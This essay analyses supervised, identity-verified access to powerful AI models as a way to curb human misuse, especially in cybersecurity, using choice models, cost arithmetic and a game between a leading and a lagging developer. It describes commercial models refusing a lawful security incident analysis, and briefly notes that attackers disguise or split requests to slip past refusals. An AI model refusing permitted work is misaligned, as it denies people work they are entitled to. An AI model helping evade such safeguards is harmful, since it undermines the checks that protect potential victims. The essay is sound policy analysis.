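# Supervised access to powerful AI models as a means of reducing misuse

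## What supervised access is and why it might reduce misuse

Supervised access means that a provider lets identified users use a capability under stated conditions, monitors their use, and can withdraw access. In artificial intelligence, the capability is typically as useful to criminals as to honest professionals, as with finding security flaws in software. A developer with such a model could instead publish it, keep it in-house, or offer it to everybody with the risky functions blocked. In 2026, leading developers adopted supervised access for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of access for security professionals. Nuclear governance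 has a similar, older arrangement, in which states accept inspection in return for help with civilian technology. Supervision could stop a criminal, and the offer of access might also make people less inclined to become criminals, though how it would do so is less obvious.

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm to others. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it in nearly the same way and excludes accidents and incompetence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that the harm must go against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a government that trains its own model for attacks is not misusing it, so the broader definition is better when states are among the users.

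Each part of supervised access has a different function. Identifying users lets the provider hold someone responsible for misuse. Shah and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which ask for government identification, check names against lists of known terrorists and look more closely at risky customers. But identification reveals little about what a user intends. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, lists shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to such a scheme in biology. The provider therefore also asks what the user wants the model for, which Shah and colleagues compare to the review boards to which scientists submit risky protocols. The provider then monitors whether the user's behaviour matches the stated purpose, and can investigate if usage suddenly jumps or the account changes owner. It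 can withdraw access by closing one account, and can also narrow or retire a capability for everyone once the harm becomes clear.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) arranges the same elements into tiers. People could use a teaching tool anonymously, but users of research models would have to register and have their usage recorded. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and the provider would log all their activity and be able to throttle or revoke their access.

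### A file that people can copy and a tool that stays with its owner

A provider can withdraw access to a model only while no one else has a copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can supervise its use or take it back.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) builds a theory of deployment on the fact that model weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that can be run on the right computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane defines structured access as controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system that prevents the user from copying or modifying it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had suggested an earlier version called central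 access licensing, in which users would reach a capability through secure data centres and never receive the code.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot share most of the practical know-how for a technology and hold back only the dangerous part. A user either knows too little to run the technology at all or knows enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to produce text. The model was useless to anyone without a replacement for that code, but users who found one online had full use of it. Sharing information also weakens a developer's control because recipients can pass it on and cannot be made to forget it.

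Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, through software filters or rules about users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those filters or building a copy without them. Anderljung and Hazell recount that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator people could run themselves, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Developers can try to lock a model that runs on the user's own machine, with expiring licence keys or encrypted weights, but they cannot monitor what happens there. Shevlane treats access through a remote service as the standard case. Users of a remote service can still reproduce some of the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation, and quotas on queries are one defence against this.

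Structured access is broader than supervised access. A free chatbot that people use under made-up names offers structured access, since nobody can copy the model, but the access is not supervised because the provider does not know who is asking or why.

### What a tester and a criminal get

Suppose a company hires a security tester to find flaws in its software, show that an intruder could exploit them, and report back before a real intruder turns up. She wants an AI model to speed up the search. A criminal who plans to hold the company to ransom wants the same model for the same search. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from either kind of user, and the provider cannot tell which from the wording alone.

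If the developer withholds the model completely, neither the attacker nor the tester gets it, but the tester may lose more. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to favour cyber defenders, points out that attackers can use open models slightly behind the best, steal an advanced one, or, if they work for a capable state, build their own. The tester follows the rules, and so has to wait for the developer to allow access.

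Open release gives both the tester and the criminal the whole model. The tester benefits because she can adapt it to her work and keep her client's secrets on her own machine. But the criminal can also adapt it, by training away any refusals, and he keeps the file whatever the developer later decides.

A public service with refusals blocks requests that look dangerous, whoever sends them. The tester is blocked constantly. So is the criminal, unless he disguises his request or splits it into harmless-looking pieces, and he has more reason than she does to learn those tricks. In a case from July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI agent system that had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the work because their safeguards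 could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the model that had blocked the work came from a leading American developer, and GLM-5.2 came from the Chinese company Z.ai. The refusals had led a lawful user to switch to a model whose use no provider could monitor.

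Under supervised access, a security tester proves who she is, describes her job and gets access to more of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three levels of access affect the response to one request, for a working demonstration of an already public software flaw. The default model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The same model, with access for verified defenders, wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live system. A more permissive model, which OpenAI reserves for specialised authorised work under stronger checks, wrote the demonstration and tried it on a live system. A criminal has to use the public version, lie to pass the checks, or borrow an account from somebody who passed them. If he gets more access, his activity is logged under somebody's name,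 but he also has a more permissive tool than public users do.

### Stopping misuse and changing motives

Supervised access might reduce misuse in two ways that are easy to confuse. Supervision might block or catch misuse, and the offer of access might change what people want to do. The difference would show if every filter and log at the provider failed for a day and nobody outside knew. Misuse would jump if supervision had only been blocking attempts, but the jump would be small if the offer had changed motives, because fewer people would be trying.

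Monitoring that users don't suspect can catch criminals but cannot deter them. Yet Anderljung and Hazell note that detection often works best when its details, and sometimes its existence, are not widely known, as with speed cameras whose locations drivers haven't learned.

Shah and colleagues come close to connecting the claims when they describe their aim as making it "difficult or unappealing" to access dangerous capabilities inappropriately. Nearly all their proposals, from classifiers that flag suspicious requests to the protection of weights, would make such access more difficult. Their suggested penalties for evading the monitors would make an attempt less appealing, but penalizing evasion is still quite different from offering supervised access.

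For the blocking side there is even a formula. Any restriction catches some misuse and some honest use, and Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios to judge whether it is worth having:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

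The larger the product, the stronger the case for the restriction. Supervised access can raise targetedness, which here is the share of criminals' requests that a filter stops divided by the share of testers' requests it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a public filter stops 90 per cent of criminals' requests and 60 per cent of testers', a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that letting verified testers through cuts the share of their requests wrongly stopped to 5 per cent, while borrowed accounts reduce the share of criminals' requests stopped to 80 per cent. The ratio rises to 16. This calculation takes the number of attempted misuses as given, whereas the claim about motives is that supervised access will also reduce that number.

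The two claims therefore need different evidence. A provider can count blocked requests and closed accounts, but if the count drops, it cannot tell from its logs whether some people have given up on crime or moved to a model that nobody monitors. A programme can also be worth running even if it changes nobody's motives. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was getting its best tools to defenders first because it expected cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

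### The argument about motives in six premises

Offering supervised access cannot reduce misuse by a tester who would never break the law, and it may do little to deter a committed criminal. The people it might influence are in between, such as a tester who finds software flaws for a living and could sell one to the software's maker or, for more money, to a gang. The argument is that supervised access will keep people like her honest.

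1. Some actors who would otherwise seek an unsupervised capability have needs that lawful use would meet. The tester wants to do her paid work faster, and a model that helps with authorised jobs gives her that.
2. The supervised version is a close enough substitute. Raw ability is only part of this. Slow approval or a high price could send her back to a download, and so could a rule that client data must pass through the provider's servers. Hugging Face counted it as a benefit of GLM-5.2 that no attacker data left its own systems, which looser refusals at a commercial provider would not have supplied.
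3. Somebody is likely to notice misuse under supervision. If she probes a bank that never hired her, the provider has to be able to tell this from a job with permission, and she has to believe that it can.
4. Losing access would hurt. A closed account must cost her enough to outweigh the gang's money, after she has allowed for the chance that the provider never finds out.
5. Access does not help forbidden work more than it restrains it. Whatever the model teaches her or produces for her must not be worth more to a criminal career than the supervision costs that career.
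6. No comparable unsupervised source is at hand. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* already listed this as an open question in 2018: is the technology gap wide enough that actors without access cannot develop the same thing independently?

The conclusion is that offering supervised access leads to less misuse than not offering it, but this comparison depends on what access the tester would otherwise have. If the model would otherwise be withheld completely, the offer gives her something to lose but also a new means of doing harm. If she could already use a public service that refuses risky requests, she gains only the extra permissiveness, so she has less to lose and can do less additional harm. If the same model is openly released, the offer adds almost nothing, because she already has the model file.

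### Four effects and the premises beneath them

The substitution effect is the fall in demand for an unsupervised capability when a supervised one meets the same need. It rests on premises 1 and 2. A tester who downloads an unsupervised model for honest work harms nobody, so the effect reduces misuse indirectly. It does so because someone who never acquired the unrestricted model won't already have it if they are later tempted to misuse it, and can't pass it to a friend.

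Once the tester accepts the terms, the provider can see her work. The detection effect is the fall in misuse that results from exposing users to observation when they accept access, and it depends on premise 3. Anderljung and Hazell give an example from chemistry. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program, and within hours it had produced a list of over 40,000 toxins on an ordinary laptop. If such a program were available only as a remote service, its owner could log each output and who requested it, and the police could use the log to prevent an attack or trace the attacker afterwards.

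Premise 4 supports the leverage effect, in which users misuse the model less because they would lose valuable access if the provider caught them. The effect also depends on premise 3, because a provider cannot punish misuse it does not detect. Leverage grows with the quality of the model, because the tester has more to lose when she earns more with it. A provider can also use this leverage without a court or a police force.

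The assistance effect is the rise in misuse that occurs because access makes the forbidden activity easier or more likely to succeed. It counteracts the restraint, and premise 5 assumes that it is the smaller of the two. It can occur even when the user follows every rule while using the model. For example, the tester finds a flaw in her client's web server, with permission and under full monitoring. Thousands of other firms may run the same server software, and she still knows about the flaw after she finishes the job. Using it against them would be diversion, which means turning something supplied for a permitted purpose to a forbidden one, and the provider's logs would show only her permitted work.

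Premise 6 concerns the outside option, the best capability an actor can get without accepting supervision. It influences all of these effects. The supervised model has to be better than the outside option before any substitution happens. A good outside option also lets the tester do forbidden work elsewhere, where it isn't logged, and makes losing her account matter less. It also reduces the assistance effect, because a model that adds little to what a criminal already has gives him little help.

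## Whose incentives an offer of access can change

A good outside option weakens the offer more for some people than for others. A security tester with clients waiting will accept some monitoring to get a better model, but someone planning a massacre has no lawful use for the model. So the first two premises, that lawful use meets the actor's need and that the supervised version is a close enough substitute, can hold for one person and fail for another.

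### Five kinds of actor

Professionals with a lawful need are the easy case. The tester wants to find flaws faster, and a supervised model helps her do that, though slow approval or the handling of client data could make access not worth having. All four effects can apply to her. But most testers would never have sold anything to a gang, so a provider with thousands of satisfied professional users has shown only that premises 1 and 2 hold for people who posed little risk to begin with.

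A curious or careless user wants to see what the model can do, or to finish a chore without reading the rules. Accidents fall outside the definition of misuse, but curiosity can lead to it, as when a student who has broken into his own router with a model's help tries a hospital's network next. A programme for vetted professionals would not admit him, because he has no relevant job. He hardly needs it, since the public can already use highly capable models at very low cost, as Kyle Chan points out in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by participants in a US-Chinese dialogue. If a provider admitted the student under his real name, the detection effect would probably account for most of any reduction in misuse, since someone with no plan to hurt anybody has little reason to go on once he knows that his name is on the log. Leverage would add little, because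 losing the account would not matter much to him.

Profit-seeking criminals can make money from lawful use of a model only if they have a skill to sell and a client willing to buy it. An extortionist who can break into company networks might earn a living by testing them. A fraudster who sends out fake invoices has no lawful version of his trade, so a better model for honest work is worth little to him. Premise 1 therefore holds for only some of this group, and even for the extortionist, lawful work has to pay more than extortion does.

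A committed attacker wants to cause harm. No lawful use of chemistry would have satisfied the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Premise 1 fails for such an attacker, as do the substitution and leverage effects, because he has no lawful need to meet and no lawful future in which he would miss his account. The assistance effect still applies in full, and detection can still stop him if somebody acts on the log in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, relies entirely on denial to deal with such people. It calls for several simultaneous defences against terrorists, including tracking AI chips, keeping the weights of dangerous models away from rogue actors, and stopping those actors from using the models' capabilities.

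An insider, whether an employee of a vetted firm or an engineer at the developer, already has access, so an offer cannot draw him in, but a wider offer creates more insiders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider admits 100 firms with 100 users each, and that one professional in 10,000 would misuse the model given the chance. The chance that the provider has admitted at least one such person is about 63 per cent. The provider can have strong leverage over an insider, because losing his account may also mean losing his job. His misuse is harder to detect, however, because he has a good reason for nearly everything he does with the model. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a biodefence researcher. An engineer with access to the model's weights can copy them and escape supervision altogether, so in his case the security of the weights matters more than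 the terms of any offer.

### The choice in numbers

Whether an offer changes the extortionist's choice depends on amounts, and a small model makes the comparison explicit. Suppose he can spend the coming year in one of three ways:

Lawful use under supervision = L

Misuse under supervision = (s × G) − d × (F + A)

Outside option = (r × G) − c

L is the value to him of lawful work with the supervised model. G is his gain if the forbidden work succeeds. His chance of success is s with the supervised model and r with the best model he can get elsewhere. The provider detects misuse with probability d, in which case he suffers a penalty F and loses future access worth A to him. Acquiring the outside model costs c. He picks the option with the largest sum. The sums leave out risks he runs with any tool, such as a partner who talks to the police.

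The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. The attacker's gain measures how much he wants the attack to succeed, on the same scale.

| | Criminal | Committed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful work without the supervised model | 50 | 50 |
| Lawful use under supervision | 75 | 75 |
| Misuse under supervision | (0.6 × 200) − 0.5 × (100 + 50) = 45 | (0.2 × 1,000) − 0.5 × (100 + 0) = 150 |
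| Outside option | (0.4 × 200) − 20 = 60 | (0.1 × 1,000) − 20 = 80 |

Before the offer, the criminal chooses extortion because it is worth 60 to him and honest work is worth 50. The offer raises the value of honest work to 75, and he chooses it for the better income. Supervision keeps the value of misusing the account down to 45, so he has no reason to misuse it instead. If the provider detected only 20 per cent of misuse instead of 50, that value would rise to 90, and he would take the account and use it to commit crimes. His chance of success would then be 60 per cent, compared with 40 per cent using the outside model. In this example, the offer reduces crime if the provider detects more than 30 per cent of misuse, but at lower detection rates it gives the criminal a more effective tool.

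Because the offer adds 25 to the income from lawful work, it converts only criminals who could earn between 35 and 60 honestly without it. Anyone who could earn more was already honest, and anyone who could earn less still does better out of extortion. A better outside model would also change whom the offer converts. If it raised the criminal's chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, the outside option would be worth 80 and he would go back to crime, even with the supervised programme unchanged.

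The committed attacker starts with the outside model and a 10 per cent chance of success. The offer raises the value of his best choice from 80 to 150 and doubles his chance of success. Even certain detection would not deter him, because misuse would still be worth 100 to him after the penalty. This assumes that detection comes after the attack. If detection always came early enough to stop him, a detection rate of 50 per cent would halve his chance of success with the supervised model, and misuse would be worth only 50. He would then go back to the outside model and his original 10 per cent chance. At best, the provider can take away the help that the offer gave him, but his motives stay the same.

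There is an exception when the attacker misjudges the odds. Arquilla and Davis (1994), in *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies*, modelled how would-be weapons states make decisions, allowing for options that leaders overlook and for psychological and organisational bias. Suppose the attacker thinks that the provider stops 20 per cent of attempts when it really stops 80. He then values misuse at 140, so he uses the supervised model, and his true chance of success is 4 per cent, lower than if nobody had offered him anything. The same mistake has the opposite effect on the criminal, who gives up honest work worth 75 for misuse that he values at 90.

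A provider therefore faces a conflict over how much to reveal about its detection of misuse. Publicizing it deters the criminal from misusing the model and leads the attacker to go elsewhere, whereas if detection is kept secret, both misuse the model and the provider logs what they do.

Two of the model's assumptions make the offer look more effective than it is. One is that the actor must choose one way to spend his year. Extortion may be a full-time job, but selling one software flaw takes an afternoon, so better pay for honest work does not crowd it out. A tester who learned of the flaw during authorised work can keep her 75 and add the buyer's money to it. If she sells the flaw outside the provider's service, the provider has almost no chance of detecting her.

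The other assumption is that the loss of access is permanent. If a banned user can come back under another name, A shrinks to the trouble and expense of opening a new account. Companies can already do something like this. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* notes that a restricted Chinese parent company can legally obtain American AI services through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore.

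### Whether honest work draws people away from crime

The criminal in the example gives up crime because honest work starts to pay better. Software companies have made real hackers a similar offer through bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. The browser company Netscape had a programme by 1995. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* counted over 200 public programmes on the platform HackerOne by July 2019, which had brought in tens of thousands of flaws since 2013. By May 2020 HackerOne's payments had reached $100 million, about half of it from the previous year.

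These totals show that many skilled people will work for lawful pay under somebody else's conditions, which sometimes include a ban on publishing what they find. That supports premise 1 for professionals. The totals are much weaker evidence about crime, because a student who would never have dealt with a gang counts the same as one who was about to. Bounty hunters do leave older programmes, where the remaining flaws are harder to find, for better returns at newly launched ones, but this is movement between honest employers.

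Low prices are an obvious weakness of the legitimate market for software flaws. In an older report on black markets, summarised by Packet Storm, the research organisation RAND thought that bounties were becoming an attractive and legitimate source of income, but that they were still low and a major undiscovered flaw could sell for far more elsewhere. At the 2014 Black Hat security conference, a speaker proposed that the government offer very large sums for flaws and report the flaws to the software makers. BizTech (2015) reported that researchers had judged this unsustainable because price alone does not decide who wins the market. Much of the illicit trade happens in secret, which keeps many potential participants out.

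Honest buyers who offer a lower price have other advantages. Someone who reports a flaw without permission can face legal threats even if he means well, and a bounty programme gives him that permission. Cheating is also common in criminal markets. According to Packet Storm's summary, around 30 per cent of sellers in some markets for stolen cards and passwords took the money and delivered nothing, and the markets caught fewer than a fifth of them and made them complete the deal. If sellers of illicit AI tools cheated as often, a buyer who paid $20,000 per purchase would spend about $29,000 on average for each tool that arrived. Cheating makes the alternative to supervised access more expensive for a criminal who has to buy it, but not for one who can download a good open-weight model for free.

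Jobert Abma of HackerOne described a different mechanism in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. He said that bounties were never meant to compete with the black market. When many people have a reason to search, he argued, someone else can usually find the same flaw, so a criminal who keeps one secret risks losing it when another person reports it. On this account, bounties discourage crime by making its proceeds less reliable, even if the criminal never accepts a bounty.

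The same should be true of supervised AI for defenders. Suppose testers with the better model repair enough software to cut the criminal's gain from 200 to 150. His outside option falls to (0.4 × 150) − 20 = 40, which is less than the 50 he would get from honest work, although no provider has offered him anything. The committed attacker is no less determined, but has a lower chance of success because fewer flaws remain open. Unlike the four effects described earlier, this one does not depend on the actor's own access, which makes it the most promising way for an offer to influence people who would never accept it. If repairs are slow, however, a criminal who expects them may attack sooner.

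Digital piracy is another case in which people might leave an illicit supply for a lawful one, but substitution is much easier there. Someone who downloads a film illegally wants to watch it, and a legal service can supply the same film, so the two sources compete mainly on price and convenience. A tester who runs an open-weight model for honest work because supervised access is expensive or slow to get approved is in much the same position, and a cheap supervised service with quick approval could win her back. An extortionist is not in that position, because no lawful service supplies ransoms, and the comparison has no bearing on a committed attacker.

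### What happens as the outside option gets cheaper

The worked example fixes the cost of an outside model at $20,000, but such costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. It also gives an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. These figures are old and concern training from scratch. For anyone willing to use an open-weight model, the cost drops suddenly when somebody publishes one.

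*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND in August 2026, offers a framework for how such falling costs affect attempts at control. In this framework, an actor acquires a dangerous capability if it is worth more to him than it costs. Once a leading developer has shown that the capability is possible, better chips, more efficient algorithms and shared know-how usually make it ever cheaper for others to reproduce. More actors then find it worth acquiring, though none of them has become more malicious. The authorities will tolerate access for only some of these actors, so the number who want the capability but may not have it grows. Policing them may eventually take more than the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same.

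A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Each line follows from the one before:

Demand = number of actors who value the capability above its current cost

Gap = demand − number of actors the authorities tolerate

Burden = gap × yearly cost of policing one actor

Suppose, using invented figures, that the capability costs $10 million at first and that its cost falls by 90% every two years. Each fall makes ten times as many actors willing to pay for it. Suppose also that the authorities tolerate ten of these actors and that policing each of the others costs $500,000 a year.

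| | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acquiring the capability | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Actors willing to pay | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gap | 0 | 90 | 990 |
| Yearly burden | $0 | $45 million | $495 million |

With a policing budget of $100 million a year, these controls fail after about two years and eight months. An export control that doubled the cost of acquisition would delay the failure by about seven months. Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and cloud computing rules gain only a limited amount of time, because they change the decision only for actors for whom the capability is barely worth its cost.

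According to Sytsma, a control regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the simplified version, failure also requires three conditions to hold together, though not necessarily the same ones: the cost of acquisition keeps falling, the number of tolerated actors does not keep up with demand, and policing costs rise with every extra actor. Governments can do little about progress in hardware and algorithms, but they have more influence over whom they tolerate and how they police the rest.

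Supervised access acts on both of these. Actors whose needs the supervised service meets have no reason to acquire the capability themselves, however cheap it becomes, and the authorities no longer have to pursue them. If this is true of 90 per cent of the actors in the table, only 100 are still looking for their own copy after four years, the gap is 90 instead of 990, and the failure comes two years later than it otherwise would. In this example, the offer reduces the number of other actors around the attackers without deterring any of the attackers themselves. That may be the best the substitution effect can do about people whose motives it cannot change.

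Supervised users still need monitoring, but the provider can use the same software to monitor a hundred accounts or ten thousand. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors, and monitoring through a shared service seems to fit. But the actors who accept supervision are the ones with the least to hide, so those who remain outside it will probably cost more than $500,000 each to police.

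The 90 per cent is also the figure most open to doubt, because it depends on the terms of the offer. A second RAND study, *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (September 2026), models how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels that it cannot when policy makes one harder or more expensive to use relative to the other. It distinguishes cases in which users move as intended, cases in which little happens, and cases in which the policy backfires and makes proliferation worse. Identity checks could easily belong to the last group. Suppose a tester's honest work is worth 75 to her with the supervised model and 60 with an open-weight one. If the delay and paperwork of vetting reduce the value of supervised use by 20, to 55, she downloads the open model, and nobody can monitor what she does with it.

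A provider may keep its leverage over professionals long after it has lost the power to deny attackers the capabilities they need. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more actors train a model of a given performance, and the performance effect lets everyone, including the richest developers, get more performance from the same investment. As long as the supervised model is clearly better than the free one, the tester has a reason to accept monitoring and something to lose, even if the free one would have amazed her two years earlier. The attacker only needs a model good enough for his plan, whether or not a better one exists. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* predicts that dangerous capabilities will appear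 first at the developers with the most computing power and then spread, even if those developers limit access to their own models.

Customers can speed up this spread through distillation, in which case offering access improves the alternatives it competes with. OpenAI recently suspended users affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, according to the Atlantic Council. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical barriers alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation.

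Sytsma advises using the time that controls provide to restrict the other things an attack requires, since these may stay scarce after the models become widely available. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a designer of toxins, who still needs the ingredients. A propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic, and platforms could make these harder to get by checking identities or charging a small fee. In the choice model, such measures make an attack less likely to succeed or increase the money or effort it takes, whether or not the attacker uses a supervised model.

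## Offering rivals access in exchange for restraint

Unlike the tester and the extortionist, who choose among models that others have built, a government with its own laboratories or a developer a few months behind the leading one can also build a comparable model itself. No outside provider would supervise that model or be able to withdraw it. An offer of access to such a rival therefore has to secure a promise not to build one, and the rival will want some assurance that the offer will last.

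*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between two states in which one offers the other access in exchange for restraint. The precedent for this bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numerical results are provisional.

### A leader, a laggard and a permanent threat

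The bargain takes place in a game between a leader and a laggard. Each player's AI knowledge is counted in discoveries, and the gap is how many more the leader has. In every period, each player decides whether to do research, which costs money and has a fixed probability of producing a discovery. Research also creates a risk that a new system will fail when a player first uses it, which would hurt both players.

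Ordinary discoveries bring a steady income. A player collects all the income from a discovery that only they know about, and the two split it equally if both know. Any discovery that advances the leading edge may turn out to be transformative AI, which here means a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic situation. Making that breakthrough ends the race, and in every later period the player who made it gains and the other loses. Neither player knows how many discoveries away transformative AI is.

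If the players ignore each other's past behaviour, they usually race. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The leader gives up half the income from what it shares but no longer risks losing the race. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and avoids the leader's mistakes because it receives only what the leader has already tried. Both suffer fewer failures because only one experiments.

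No court enforces this agreement. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard does research even once, both go back to racing permanently. Each player compares what it would gain by cheating now with what it would lose later in a permanent race.

### A case in which only one gap works

In the worked case, each player has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning it values income in the next period at 0.95 of income today. Research costs 1 per period and has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery that advances the leading edge has a 0.1 chance of being transformative. Failures by one researching player cost both players 0.25 per period on average. A piece of knowledge earns 0.9 per period, winning the race earns 1 per period, and losing it costs 4 per period.

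Stafford and Trager find that both players keep the bargain at a gap of 2, but the laggard breaks it at a gap of 1 and the leader breaks it at 3 or more. The values below, calculated from the rules of their game, show why. They exclude income from each player's starting knowledge. The leader's values are for the moment after an ordinary discovery, when it has to decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard abstains | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
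|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

The laggard's −2.4 comes from three things that can happen in each period of the bargain. There is a 36 per cent chance that the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares something, which is worth 8.55 to the laggard, counting all its future income. There is a 4 per cent chance that the leader reaches transformative AI, in which case the laggard loses 76. The laggard loses another 0.25 on average from the leader's failures.

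Laggard's expected value per period = (0.36 × 8.55) − (0.04 × 76) − 0.25 = −0.21

This totals −2.4 over a game that may end in any period, with later periods counting for less. The shared knowledge barely makes up for the prospect of losing. The laggard accepts the bargain at a gap of 2 only because racing would be worse. At a gap of 1, it prefers to race because a single lucky discovery could bring it level.

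The leader, by contrast, has less reason to share knowledge in exchange for the laggard's restraint as the gap grows, because the laggard becomes less likely to catch up. If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader withholds knowledge at every gap, even though the laggard would now accept the bargain at any of them. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because the leader will share only if it fears losing.

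The results depend on how much ordinary AI is worth. If it is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If it is worth more but failures do serious harm, the leader may share access whatever the size of the gap, just to stop the laggard from causing failures of its own. If ordinary AI is extremely valuable, no gap leads the laggard to hold back.

The offer in the worked case goes only to a rival that could plausibly win. That could encourage a state that would otherwise have stayed out to start a programme so that it will be offered access in exchange for stopping. Helping a laggard catch up is also not always safe. A companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), found that a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is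 close behind cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

The bargain can sometimes hold even when nobody can check whether the laggard is keeping to it. In one extension of the game, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge, but it can't openly use what it discovers, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never shares. But if transformative AI is a long way off or failures do enough damage, secret research isn't worth the expense, and the laggard abstains.

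In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to share something on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery. This can work too, but a run of bad luck may leave an honest leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this apart from cheating.

### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

A leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the laggard falls further behind while it is being paid to do nothing.

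Suppose that the laggard starts two discoveries behind and would give up racing for good if it fell five behind. Once the gap reaches five, the leader no longer faces competition and stops paying. At a gap of four, the laggard knows that the leader's next discovery will end its income, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this, so it has no reason to pay at four. The same reasoning then rules out payment at three and at two, so the arrangement never starts.

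Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. It could return to the race as easily in ten years as today, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise.

Paying the laggard in cash can work too. If discoveries are rare, even the last stage of payments lasts long enough that the laggard is content to take them. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only cash works. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far away.

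### Lending use instead of sharing knowledge

Instead of knowledge or cash, the leader can offer the laggard supervised access to its model. The laggard can then use the model without learning how to build one, and the leader can close the laggard's account. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote, as access through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model on the provider's computers), but they don't model it.

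Suppose that, in the worked case, the leader lends the use of one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard earns as much from this access as it would from the knowledge itself. If the laggard breaks the bargain, it loses everything it has borrowed, whereas before it would have kept what it had learned. Losing one borrowed discovery would lower its payoff by 8.55, which is more than the 4.1 by which it preferred racing to abstaining at a gap of 1. Access therefore makes the laggard's promise much more believable.

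The leader's promise becomes less credible as its lead grows. The laggard learns nothing, so a starting gap of two discoveries widens to three after the leader's first discovery and four after its second. If the leader then cuts the laggard off, it also recovers the half of the income it had given up. Cutting the laggard off at that point is worth 52.9 to the leader, while continuing is worth at most 43.9. A laggard that can foresee this does better to race from the start, so the bargain fails much as it did with cash.

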